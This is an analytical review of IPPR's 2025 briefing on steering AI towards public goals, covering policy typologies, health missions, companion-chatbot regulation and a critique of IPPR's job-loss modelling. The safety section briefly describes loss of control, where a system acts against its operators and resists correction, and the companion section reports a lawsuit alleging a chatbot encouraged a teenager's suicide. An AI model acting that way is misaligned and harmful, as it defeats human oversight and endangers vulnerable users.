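# IPPR's "The New Politics of AI": the case for directing AI towards public goals

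## The report's argument that AI policy lacks a direction

*The new politics of AI*, by Carsten Jung, is a policy briefing about what societies should use artificial intelligence (AI) for and who should decide. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank founded in 1988, published it on 7 February 2025, just before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Jung was IPPR's head of AI at the time. According to a column about the briefing in the New Statesman's *The Research Brief*, he had earlier worked as an economist at the Bank of England, and IPPR was historically associated with the modernising wing of the Labour Party.

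The French hosts of the summit wanted to steer AI "away from misuse and abuse and towards opportunities and benefits". Jung read this as the start of a period in which governments would ask what AI is for as well as how risky it is. He writes for governments in general, with examples from Britain, the EU, the United States and South Korea.

### Why the ends need choosing early

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code after training on many existing examples. A person gives an AI agent an objective, and the agent plans and carries out the steps itself, for instance by searching the web, placing orders or testing a program.

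Jung starts from the speed of AI progress. In 2024, when a slowdown had looked possible, the cost of using a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell a hundredfold in twelve months, and by the end of the year newer models were getting top scores in tests of scientific reasoning. The evidence of rapid progress has since grown stronger. IPPR's April 2026 follow-up, *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 completed, about half of the time, software tasks that would take a skilled engineer nearly 12 hours. But the argument doesn't depend on further progress, because Jung holds that even the AI of early 2025 could do an economy great good or great harm, depending on how organisations chose to use it. In IPPR's earlier modelling of Britain, the outcomes ranged from 8 million lost jobs to none.

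Jung then argues that AI agents, systems that make decisions and act on them, "are not just tools – they are actors" and require a new kind of policymaking. In *Revealed* (2025), IPPR's press release for the briefing, he repeated this point and said it sets AI apart from past technologies.

It is less clear how much the report's argument depends on the claim that AI has agency. Jung mainly compares AI with things that nobody would call actors, such as the car and electricity. Most of the uses he wants to encourage, such as preventing illness, would be worth encouraging even if AI were only a very good tool. Agency matters most in a narrower set of cases, such as artificial companions and bots that join in arguments on social media, where it is an open question what dealings, if any, people should have with machines. In other cases, the argument rests on the speed and scale of AI. Jung more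 or less grants this when he writes that AI did not create the need for goal-driven innovation policy, but made it crucial to get that policy right.

Jung considers the matter urgent because early decisions are hard to undo. He compares AI to the car. From the 1920s, planners, politicians and businesses in many Western cities made room for cars, with some forecasting but too little thought for the social effects. Planners in Los Angeles built highways through established neighbourhoods, and commerce gradually moved to the suburbs. Drawing on the historian Lewis Mumford, Jung says this led to distances too long to walk, less access to public space, and housing that separated people into enclaves of similar residents. He also cites Peter Hall, another historian of cities, for the point that planners began to pay attention to the inner-city poor only in the 1960s. Jung credits the car with great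 growth and social progress, but he agrees with Mumford that better planning at the start would have made people's lives permanently better.

The example of the car illustrates lock-in well, but it is weaker evidence for early steering, because it gives much less reason to think that governments will make early choices well. In Jung's own account, the authorities did steer. They built highways to accommodate cars, but without a good idea of the consequences. By 1923, traffic in some American cities was already bad enough that people talked of barring cars from downtown streets, and it isn't obvious that even a well-meaning planner that year could have foreseen the suburbs of 1960.

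### Three kinds of AI policy

Jung argues that the goals for AI need to be chosen early, but that hardly anyone is choosing them. He divides existing policy into two kinds, gives each a mildly disparaging name, and proposes a third kind alongside them.

| | Goal | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationism | More use of AI, by making it better, cheaper and easier to adopt | Access to capital, digital infrastructure and talent | The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan; public investment in supercomputers |
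| Safety-ism | Avoiding clearly identified risks | Safety testing, privacy safeguards, checks against bias | The EU AI Act; AI safety institutes in the UK, the US and Singapore |
| Directionism | Steering innovation towards important social problems | Incentives for services and research that address those problems | Specific missions and milestones, for example in preventive health or climate |

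A mission here is a social goal with a target and a date, around which several government departments organise their policies. The incentives Jung has in mind include targeted funding, public purchasing and conditions on the use of public infrastructure. He wants to add directionism to the other two approaches. He writes that acceleration is crucial for making AI widely available and that risk policy is crucial too, but neither involves a view about which uses are worth having. The column of examples shows how new the idea was in February 2025, since it lists existing plans, laws and institutions for accelerationism and safety-ism but only a suggestion for directionism.

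Jung finds the same gap in the way people talk about alignment, the field's word for getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Developers align individual models, for example by training a chatbot not to be rude or give instructions for making a biological weapon. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they preferred. Much less work goes into aligning deployment, meaning how an economy uses those models overall. Even if every model in a health service were polite, accurate and safe, the service could still spend nearly all of its AI budget on treating illness and almost nothing on preventing it, and nobody could detect this problem by testing any single model. Jung suggests that deployment is neglected because social goals are fuzzy and disputed, and because pursuing them involves many firms,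 departments and pieces of infrastructure at once. He calls his remedy "system alignment policies".

The distinction is sound, and it is probably the most useful idea in the briefing. But the briefing takes too narrow a view of model alignment, as if it were mostly about manners and forbidden topics. If agents really are actors, we have to consider whether they reliably do what people ask before we consider what to ask of them.

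### What is new about the politics

Jung calls this a new politics because experts cannot choose AI's goals on everybody's behalf. An engineer can measure whether a model leaks private data, but whether a country should use AI to tackle childhood obesity or housing costs, and how much it should spend on either, depends on what people value. Jung therefore wants far more democratic involvement in AI policy than is usual for a technical subject. He sets out six elements he expects to shape the debate, with the advantages and drawbacks of each.

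Jung begins with monitoring, because governments can't direct AI without knowing what it is used for. The British government's study of the AI sector covers industries and technologies but not the problems that firms use AI to solve, so a minister can learn from it that there is AI in "health and wellness" but little more. Jung admits that better monitoring would need a lot of data. He also wants politicians to replace lines like "AI will boost growth" with specific goals, such as cutting childhood obesity by a quarter by 2035, though he concedes that the public has limited attention for the details of such targets. On new and sensitive matters, such as agents on social media, he wants governments to consult citizens through assemblies, polls and user feedback. He compares this to using human feedback to train a model, but on the scale of a society. People's goals conflict, however, and somebody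 still has to rank them.

Iterative release means letting firms launch products quickly and correcting course after public discussion. The serious drawback, which Jung also raises about cars, is that harm may come before the correction, and a product is hard to withdraw once people have built around it. He cites social media as a precedent, since firms had years of freedom before laws on online harms arrived. Market-driven adoption lets firms choose how to use AI, within the law. It is the fastest route, but it doesn't guarantee that AI goes where a mission needs it. Guardrails for military use would give the public some assurance about work that governments mostly keep secret, though some people would see any limit as a handicap against rival states.

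The list mixes Jung's own proposals with views he attributes to others, so as a programme it would recommend both steering and not steering AI. He asks for monitoring, specific goals and citizen engagement. Market-driven adoption is the position of opponents such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI firms free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". Jung agrees with them about many sectors but not about public health, where he thinks markets on their own put AI investment in the wrong places. He also attributes fast release with later adjustment to other people, and offers a more careful version of it. The military item is partly a forecast (OpenAI had announced work on national security in October 2024) and partly a request. Jung writes that the weight a country gives to each element will determine its overall approach, but he doesn't propose any weights. He also doesn't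 explain what should happen when a citizens' assembly and an elected minister want different things, which seems like the first problem this kind of politics would face.

### The 2023 version of the case

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, IPPR published *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* (Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, 2023), which proposed that governments build AI policy on three pillars. One was public value, pursued through an industrial strategy that would use subsidies, taxes and public infrastructure to steer AI towards goals such as better health. Another was supervision by an "Advanced AI Monitoring Hub" with the technical means to query AI companies' usage data directly, much as financial supervisors can examine detailed data on banks' mortgages. The third was competition policy, to keep a few firms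 from dominating the market. A footnote contains an early version of IPPR's later argument about deployment, that aligning products and their use with public value is "equally important" as aligning models.

In the press release for that paper, *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (IPPR, 2023), however, Jung mainly criticised self-regulation, which he said had failed for social media and for finance. By 2025 the public-value pillar had grown into a briefing of its own, which reduces supervision to monitoring, without the hub or its access to company data, and barely mentions competition policy. Other writers on the left still focused on market power. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) warn that Labour's approach to AI risks reinforcing technology monopolies and sidelining public benefit, and they ask for wider access, independent research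 and forms of ownership that tie new technology to the public good. They share Jung's worry about public benefit, but are also concerned with who owns and controls the technology.

### Whether safety policy deals only in "clearly defined risks"

In 2023 Jung and Srinivasa Desikan complained that the British government defined safety too narrowly. They divided the risks of AI into misuse, accidents and structural harms such as rising inequality, and listed a "lack of controllability of powerful AI systems" under accidents. In 2025 Jung adopted a narrow definition himself, describing safety-ism as aiming to avoid clearly defined risks, whatever the application and however advanced the system.

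That is a fair description of some safety policy, including the parts of the EU AI Act that Jung discusses, which deal with known problems such as bias, inaccuracy and manipulation. But it fits his other example, the safety institutes, poorly. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers gave the new body the mission of minimising surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI". That means working on risks that nobody has clearly defined yet, and the institute concentrates on those from advanced AI. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still describes its purpose as a scientific understanding of those risks, and in its account of its work it tells governments to act on "emerging risks". Loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it, is the clearest example, because researchers disagree about how likely it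 is and how it would happen.

The label matters because of what follows from it. If safety is a list of known hazards with a test for each, a government can hand the list to technicians and turn to the question of ends. If nobody knows how to keep very capable agents under control, then how fast to deploy them, and whether to deploy some of them at all, are questions of safety and of direction at once. Jung comes close to this when he recommends slower adoption where the social effects are unclear, but he files that advice under directionism. (IPPR kept the definition in 2026, in a paper that also doubts whether anyone can be certain of making the latest models safe.)

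Correcting the label still leaves the gap that Jung points to, because safety work, even in the broad sense, is mainly about what to avoid. An institute that did this work perfectly would leave a country with controllable AI but no particular idea of what to do with it.

### Whether Britain's plan lacks direction

Jung's example of accelerationism also needs testing. He cites the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) as a case of policy with little preference about how people use AI. Ministers commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford and published it on 13 January 2025, less than four weeks before Jung's briefing came out. Clifford made fifty recommendations under three aims: to lay the foundations of computing power, data, skills and regulation; to spread AI through public services and the economy; and to grow British companies at the frontier, so that the country would be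 "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

The argument fits much of Clifford's plan. His numerical targets for the foundations were for inputs, such as at least twenty times more public computing capacity for AI research by 2030 and tens of thousands of newly trained professionals. But about half a dozen of his recommendations refer to the Labour government's five missions. Clifford wanted each mission to have its own AI lead, who would look for problems that the technology might solve. He also wanted "mission-focused" programme directors to allocate public computing power, possibly on the model of the US defence research agency DARPA, and the boards in charge of the missions to lead national tenders for AI. He urged the government to use its purchasing power to shape the market. Ministers agreed to all of this in the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), issued the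 same day, and put the mission leads on a list of quick wins for the summer. These are directionist tools by Jung's own definition, which includes targeted support and public procurement.

On the day the plan was published, Jung said in IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025) that the government had "fired the starting gun on giving AI deployment more strategic direction". In the briefing, a few pages after classing the plan as accelerationist, he credits it with foreseeing AI as a core technology for missions, but objects that the programme directors are only one lever. IPPR's later wording is softer than the briefing's table. In *The direction of AI innovation in the UK*, published in April 2025, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) wrote that the plan "hints at" aligning AI with the missions, and they matched each of their four recommendations to something already in it.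 They also reprinted the three-way classification almost unchanged. A year later, Powell and Jung conceded in a note under a timeline of European AI policy that the plan "has some directional elements".

So the charge that the plan lacks direction is too strong, but it is fair to say that the plan focuses on adopting AI without setting goals for what adoption should achieve. An AI lead for the health mission starts from the technology and looks for places to use it, and none of Clifford's recommendations on adoption sets out how much AI should improve people's health, or by when. Ministers put a similar emphasis on adoption a year later, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress update. The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, wrote there that the government had launched the plan "to set a clear direction", and he could point to public uses such as AI assistance with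 a third of the health service's chest X-rays. But the ambition that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, set for the country in the same document was to be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7.

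## How the report proposes to steer AI

Jung starts from a social goal and works back to the uses of AI that would help reach it. He takes this approach from mission-based industrial policy, whose best-known advocate is the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Under mission-based policy, governments choose a problem to solve, such as ill health, rather than an industry or technology to support, as they did under older industrial policy.

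### The health mission, step by step

The main example is a mission to add ten years to healthy life expectancy, the number of years people can expect to live in good health, by 2035. The government would first split this into sub-targets. For prevention, Jung suggests improving children's health and the food environment, roughly the food on sale around people. For cure, he suggests better drug discovery and personalised treatment. Officials would then compare each sub-target with what firms are already building. Jung sees a deployment gap in prevention, since British health AI firms work mostly on diagnosis, treatment and efficiency. The government would use funding, tax, procurement and access to public infrastructure to draw firms into prevention. It would measure the results and drop the incentives that don't work, but keep the goal.

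Jung doesn't explain why markets neglect prevention, but a standard economic reason is that no particular customer pays for it. A firm can sell a better scanner to a hospital, but the savings from preventing a child's illness appear decades later and in somebody else's budget.

The steps are harder to apply to a real product. Jung mentions EatingAI, a British application that gives people individual advice on nutrition. He thinks such advice could do a lot of good, but it doesn't change the food in the shops, and he doesn't describe an AI product that would. Software could help manufacturers take sugar out of their recipes, but they probably wouldn't want to use it without a tax or a rule. Jung accepts in general that better AI won't be enough without other policies, such as reaching people through community health centres.

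The measuring step is difficult because other policies can affect the same sub-target. Suppose a government taxes sugar, opens clinics and subsidises AI for prevention, and childhood obesity then falls. The sub-target has worked as a goal, but the fall doesn't show whether the AI subsidy was worth the money. To find out, officials would need a comparison, such as one between regions that got the technology at different times. Jung promised metrics for the direction of AI deployment in later work.

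The target of ten more healthy years by 2035 looks more like an illustration than a plan. Meeting it would mean adding about one healthy year of life every calendar year, in countries where Jung says progress has stalled since the turn of the millennium. His other sample mission is a "fact-checked and trusted online information ecosystem by 2030", and it is hard to see how a government would know whether it had achieved this.

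### Which uses need a mission

Jung would reserve missions for problems where the goal is clear but progress is poor, such as preventing illness, making housing affordable and speeding up the energy transition. Where business already serves the public well enough, or a regulator can make sure it does, he would leave AI to existing rules. He includes customer service bots, coding assistants and finance in this group, and asks Britain's financial regulators to work out their own plans for adoption. Where AI could change society a great deal and nobody yet knows what the goal should be, he advises governments to slow adoption, experiment and adjust. His examples are AI companions, AI agents on social media and personalised AI news.

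"The New Politics of AI" in effect applies two tests. It calls for a mission where society has a clear goal that markets are failing to meet, and for caution where the technology is changing social life in ways that raise new questions. Uses that meet neither condition stay with the existing regulators, which is close to the British default. A ministerial answer of January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a system that regulates AI "at the point of use" through data protection, competition, equality and sectoral law.

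The sorting is sensible, but the right category for a use can change. In February 2025 Jung thought that coding assistants might need no further policy. Fourteen months later, Powell and Jung listed the automation of coders' work among the reasons for public anxiety about jobs. The categories also overlap. One of Jung's missions is a trusted information ecosystem, yet he lists AI-generated news and social media bots as too new to direct, though they would greatly affect whether people can trust what they read online. A government would need to re-sort uses regularly, and Jung doesn't say who should do it or what evidence should justify moving a use from one category to another.

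### Slowing down: the case of AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or a partner. Jung reported that in 2024 Replika had 30 million users and Character.AI had 20 million. Researchers had warned of addiction and long-term psychological effects, and a lawsuit alleged that a Character.AI bot had encouraged a teenager's suicide. Jung thought that testing before release could prevent the worst behaviour, and that the EU AI Act and perhaps Britain's Online Safety Act would help. He was more interested in questions that testing cannot settle, such as what relationships with machines we want, whether firms should be free to profit from making them addictive, and whether democracy needs online conversation to be between humans.

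Jung argues that people can't answer such questions until they have some experience of the products, so governments should slow the rollout and learn as they go. He compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out a product under supervision before general release. His version would be much larger, involve real users from the start, and consider social effects as well as legal compliance.

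Jung offers no means of carrying out this advice. The tools he lists for this category, reporting and monitoring frameworks and "agile policy", don't slow anything down. To hold a product back, a regulator needs something like a licence, an age limit, a cap on users or approval in stages. Jung cites ChatGPT as an encouraging precedent because, he says, it was released gradually from 2022, which gave society time to discuss it. But OpenAI chose that pace and could have chosen another. The release was gradual only in the sense that stronger models followed weaker ones, since the public could sign up from the start. The more users a very large sandbox has, the more a government learns from it, but the closer it comes to an ordinary launch.

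Jung's hope for the Online Safety Act turned out to be misplaced. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, explains in its guidance *AI chatbots and online regulation* that the Act doesn't cover some chatbots that interact only with their own user and don't search several websites or databases. The law firm CMS pointed out that this may exclude apps like Replika, one of Jung's two examples.

Under pressure from lawmakers and lawsuits, Character.AI announced in October 2025, before the law required it, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle several suits, including one by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle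 lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

In April 2026 two new Acts gave British ministers the powers they had lacked, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). Under the Crime and Policing Act, ministers can extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots, but only to deal with illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, they can make services restrict children's access to the whole product or to particular features. In June, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, ministers announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026) that "romantic companion" chatbots would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. Other chatbots would have to restrict similar intimate functions for under-18s. Ministers expected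 the protections to take effect in spring 2027, and by September a new government under Burnham had confirmed that date for the social media ban for under-16s, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026).

The age limit is the kind of restraint that Jung's list of tools lacked, but it may target the wrong products. Critics cited in CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) object that it covers sexual and romantic role-play but not general companions on which a child can come to depend emotionally. The same article reports that after Character.AI's ban, smaller developers built replacement services that were generally far less safe and advertised them to the displaced teenagers on social media. This bears on Jung's proposal because it suggests that slowing one firm may not slow the market, and may even make it worse.

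The European Commission has come closer to Jung's idea. Its proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would make firms avoid features "likely to create emotional dependencies" in chatbots that minors can use. Firms would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that this is hard to apply. A bot that tells a lonely child it missed them has done nothing obviously harmful that day, and the dependency may take months to form. The Commission would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, which would weaken the illusion of a friend who knows the child. The proposal makes an exception for safety because memory can also protect children, for example if a child spoke of suicide the night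 before.

In the United States, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, three of them in force by September 2026. Common requirements include telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors and having a procedure for users in crisis. New York has since gone further by banning a dozen features in companion chatbots for under-18s from 1 January 2027, and California now requires developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

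Most of this is safety policy for children, made after the products had spread. Ofcom reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. Its survey found that 9 per cent of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. This is the sort of monitoring Jung asked for. But lawmakers have given far less attention to his larger question, about what part artificial companions should play in adult life, than to protecting minors.

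### Five recommendations without a price

To make missions work for AI, Jung recommends that governments do five things:

1. Set missions with sub-targets, deadlines, budgets and measures of progress. A prime minister or senior minister should champion them, and a central body should be able to draw resources from different departments.
2. Connect the missions explicitly to incentives for deploying AI, and spell out the skills and infrastructure that the AI will need.
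3. Spend more on incentives in priority areas, since most existing missions are too small to move an economy.
4. Ringfence a large fund, on the model of DARPA, for long-term research with uncertain returns, including work on prevention, where nobody has yet found a business model.
5. Bring industry, academia and civil society together, partly through funding competitions that specifically require AI-driven solutions.

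Jung doesn't estimate the cost of any of these. He suggests that if AI brings large economic gains, governments could pay for the incentives without changing overall tax levels much. But the incentives have to come first, and the gains may not arrive. His benchmark is NASA, which received 0.7 per cent of American GDP in the 1960s. The same share of Britain's GDP today would be roughly £20 billion a year. Jung doesn't ask for that much, but without any figure a finance minister can't weigh the plan against more nurses or lower taxes.

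The competitions that require AI also fit poorly with the rest of the method, because a mission is meant to fix the goal and leave the means open. A competition restricted to AI would fund an AI app even if a community health centre would prevent more illness.

### What the precedents show

Jung takes the Apollo programme as the model for steering AI. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely by the end of the decade. NASA, universities and companies such as Boeing and IBM worked towards it. Jung, following Mazzucato, traces GPS and modern laptops and phones back to the technology that resulted.

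Apollo shows that a government can reach a hard technical goal on time if it pays enough. It is less helpful as a guide to public health, because NASA was the customer, could tell whether the rocket worked, and didn't need millions of people to change how they lived. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon couldn't fix its inner cities. Mazzucato takes up the question in *Mission Economy* (2021). She agrees that social missions are harder, because they need political and behavioural change as well as technology, and concludes that citizens must help to shape them. That is a reasonable answer about how to run a social mission, but it doesn't show that one will succeed.

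The newer precedents are closer to what Jung wants, but he finds fault with most of them. The Korean New Deal of 2020 had a large budget, $135 billion, and regular evaluation. The EU's Horizon Europe research programme set clear targets, such as 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030, but spread its budget across a great many areas of work. Britain's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund coordinated businesses, local authorities and universities well, according to an interim evaluation that Jung cites, but it was small and short-lived. He mainly reports the programmes' spending, design and coordination, and doesn't show that any of them solved the social problem it was meant to address.

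The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the most instructive case, relied mainly on tax credits for clean energy. Jung says it led to a boom in clean manufacturing that "might well continue after the change in government". In July 2025, five months after he wrote that, President Trump signed a budget law that ended the credits for buying electric cars at the end of September and cut short those for wind and solar power, though some others, such as those for nuclear power, lasted longer. The credits had attracted a great deal of private money while investors could count on them. But a mission with a 2035 deadline has to last through at least two British general elections, and the high-level political commitment Jung recommends only helps while the same politicians are in office.

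### Objections from economics

Economists have long doubted that governments know enough to steer innovation. Officials would have to find out where AI is missing, and whether that is because markets undervalue it or because it doesn't work. Rapid change makes this harder. The Tony Blair Institute's *Accelerating the Future* warns that traditional tools such as subsidies may work poorly in such uncertain conditions, and the institute prefers to speed up the adoption of AI across the economy. Mazzucato usually replies that, in a mission, officials choose a problem and let many competing teams look for solutions, so they don't have to guess which team will succeed. Powell and Jung added in 2026 that choosing priority sectors and funding innovation isn't enough, and that governments need to work closely with experts in each sector to make missions specific. This is a better answer than the 2025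 briefing gave, but it requires a lot of expertise inside government.

It also brings officials closer to the firms they are trying to steer. Industries try to shape the policies that affect them, and AI companies are already doing so. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write American states' chatbot safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products. Large subsidies would give firms even more reason to lobby. Jung wants industry inside his innovation networks and invites AI firms to tell IPPR about their regulatory and financial problems, but none of his five recommendations deals with capture by industry. Published metrics would help a little, because governments would find it harder to keep funding a project that visibly misses its target.

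Evaluation is another weak point, and Jung largely agrees with the critics about it. He says the Inflation Reduction Act needed clearer targets and measures of progress, and he asks for both in his own missions. But these can't show how much of a change came from an AI subsidy and how much from a sugar tax, and he doesn't ask governments to plan comparisons that could show this.

### Leverage without frontier companies

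These proposals assume that a government can influence how people use AI even if foreign companies build it. Jung argues that it can, because AI creates value only in combination with things such as skills, infrastructure, domain knowledge and customers' trust. As AI gets cheaper, these become the bottleneck, and whoever has them can earn much of the profit and influence what the AI does. Britain's life sciences sector and Germany's manufacturers are examples of where countries have these strengths.

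The economics is sound as long as AI stays cheap and several companies sell it. If a country depends on one or two suppliers, they can raise prices or withdraw access, which makes its domain knowledge worth less. The advantage also shrinks if AI learns to do the skilled work itself, a real possibility given IPPR's own estimates of how much professional work AI could transform. Powell and Jung put more weight on market power in 2026. They recommended enforcing competition rules against the big technology companies and investing in alternatives such as open-source AI, and wrote that turning a stronger AI sector into strategic leverage "takes more work" than using it for growth or security.

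A country can also have these factors without its government controlling them. A drug company's knowledge, for example, belongs to the company. The British state has real power in health care because it runs hospitals, holds data and pays most of the bills. It has almost no such power over AI companions, since an app like Replika needs little more than a user with a phone. To influence these apps, governments rely on setting conditions for market entry, which gives those with big markets an advantage. The European Commission, for example, has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, ChatGPT must therefore meet extra duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing.

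## The evidence from IPPR's studies of jobs and AI firms

Jung's argument relies on two pieces of research he did with Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan. His claim that Britain could lose 8 million jobs to AI, or none, comes from their March 2024 study of jobs. Their April 2025 database of British AI firms supports his claim that businesses leave socially valuable uses of AI undeveloped.

### How GPT-4 scored 22,000 tasks

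In *Transformed by AI*, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024) estimated how much of Britain's work generative AI could speed up. They took 22,000 tasks from O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and matched the occupations to Britain's Labour Force Survey. They then asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no to whether a person in the occupation could do each task at least 50 per cent faster with GPT-4 or a similar model. An occupation's exposure is the weighted share of its tasks that got a yes.

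They did this for two kinds of AI. "Here and now" AI is roughly the chatbot of 2023. "Integrated" AI is an equally capable model that can also use an organisation's data and software, for example to place an order. For integrated AI, they told GPT-4 to answer no if a task involved authority, high stakes or a lot of empathy, or if somebody would first have to reorganise the work, for instance by installing cameras. Checking whether a company keeps to its labour agreements counts as exposed to integrated AI but not to "here and now" AI, while leading a classroom discussion counts as exposed to neither.

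Weighted by hours worked, 11 per cent of British tasks were exposed to existing AI and 59 per cent to integrated AI. Secretaries and personal assistants had the highest exposure to existing AI, at 69 per cent. Manual tasks had no exposure to existing AI and only 10 per cent exposure to integrated AI.

The 2025 briefing's figure of 70 per cent for knowledge work comes from the same data. About half of all hours go on knowledge work, which the researchers divided into three types of task. They found that 70, 72 and 78 per cent of these were exposed to integrated AI. Jung wrote that generative AI could significantly transform up to 70 per cent of knowledge work, and IPPR changed this to "transformed or replaced" in its press release. But the researchers had only asked GPT-4 whether a person could work faster with AI. They noted in 2024 that exposure would be much lower if they counted only tasks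 that AI could do entirely by itself.

The researchers also scored a sample of tasks themselves, and agreed with GPT-4 on 87 per cent of them for existing AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. Both figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear to be. If only 11 per cent of tasks are exposed to existing AI, answering no every time would match GPT-4 on 89 per cent of them. For integrated AI, two people who answered yes at random 59 per cent of the time would agree on about half the tasks, so 76 per cent is better than chance but still moderate. The appendix also gives a correlation of 0.8 for a sample of 250 tasks, but yes-or-no answers with these rates of agreement can't correlate that closely, so the figure must come from some other comparison. Many of the disagreements were about research, analysis and monitoring, which make up a good deal of office work.

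### From exposure to lost jobs

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan turned these scores into three scenarios for each kind of AI.

| Scenario | Existing AI: jobs lost | Existing AI: extra output | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 0 | £92bn | 0 | £305bn |
| Central case | 545,000 | £64bn | 4.4 million | £144bn |
| Displacement only | 1.5 million | 0 | 7.9 million | 0 |

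The calculation assumes that workers do every exposed task 50 per cent faster and the rest at the old speed. If *e* is the exposed share of a job, output per worker rises by 0.5 × *e*, and the researchers use wages to value the extra output. In an augmented job, everybody stays and produces more, while in a displaced job total output stays the same, so an employer with *N* workers needs only *N* / (1 + 0.5*e*). With 59 per cent exposure across a workforce of 33 million, this formula gives about 7.5 million lost jobs, close to the published 7.9 million.

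In the central case, AI displaces jobs with more than 40 per cent exposure and augments the others. For example, if 100 payroll clerks have 60 per cent exposure, each can do 30 per cent more work, so 77 can handle the old workload and 23 lose their jobs. If 100 warehouse supervisors earning £30,000 each have 30 per cent exposure, each can do 15 per cent more work, all keep their jobs, and the economy gains £450,000 of output a year.

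The researchers give no reason for setting the threshold at 40 per cent. This threshold makes job losses jump from zero at 39 per cent exposure to 17 in every hundred workers at 41 per cent.

The published central figures for integrated AI don't seem to follow from this rule either. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe two-thirds of jobs as highly exposed to integrated AI. If that means above 40 per cent, only a third of jobs are left to augment, and AI helps least in those. Yet in the study, augmenting them adds £144 billion, nearly half of what augmenting every job would add. For that to be right, these jobs would have to pay about three times as much as the others, but the study's chart shows exposure to integrated AI spread fairly evenly across wage levels. Perhaps the researchers used a higher threshold for integrated AI, but they don't mention one.

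### Why the scenarios differ

For a given kind of AI, all three scenarios assume the same exposure and the same gain in speed, and that employers use AI wherever they can. They differ in what they assume about demand. In the best case, customers buy everything that the faster workers produce. In the worst case, customers buy the same amount as before, so employers need fewer people, and those who lose their jobs never find others. The central case applies the first assumption to jobs below the line and the second to jobs above it. The gap between 8 million lost jobs and none therefore comes from what Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assumed about demand.

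The model doesn't include policies such as taxes, subsidies or rules either, so it can't support the researchers' conclusion that the outcome "hugely depends on policy choices". That conclusion may still be true, since a government that hires more carers, for example, creates demand for work that AI can't easily do. But in the 2025 briefing Jung attributes the outcome to whether organisations use AI to automate work or to produce more and better things, without considering whether anyone will buy the extra output. A copywriter who produces 30 per cent more copy keeps her job only if somebody wants the extra copy, as the researchers acknowledge in the 2024 study.

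Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call the worst case extreme and purely illustrative. They acknowledge the usual objection that when technology makes some things cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. They reply that earlier transitions took decades, that the mechanisation of textile work pushed women out of employment for generations, and that displaced workers may lack the skills for new jobs. These are good reasons to expect a painful transition, but they don't support a worst case in which no displaced worker ever finds another job.

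### How the scenario became a headline

In the study, the scenarios are "not predictions, but rather tools for thinking", but this caveat was often lost in the publicity. IPPR announced the research in *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), with "unless government acts" in the rest of the headline, and warned that the worst case was a "real possibility" if ministers left companies to act as they chose. The headline of Fortune's *AI apocalypse could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K* (2024) was more alarming, though the article quoted Jung saying that a jobs apocalypse was not inevitable. City AM's *AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years* led with the central case and put a five-year timescale in its title, but the study doesn't date its scenarios.

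IPPR has since used the numbers inconsistently. In the 2025 briefing, Jung gives the two extremes but omits the central case and the caveat. Two months later, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan wrote that they had estimated AI could "help raise growth by 13 per cent". This presents the best case as an estimate, and a one-off rise in the level of output as a rise in growth. In May 2026, IPPR (2026) also presented the worst case as an estimate, saying in a press release on workers' rights that up to eight million jobs "could eventually be displaced". Powell (2026), in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, was more careful, writing that IPPR "imagines scenarios" from eight million lost jobs to none.

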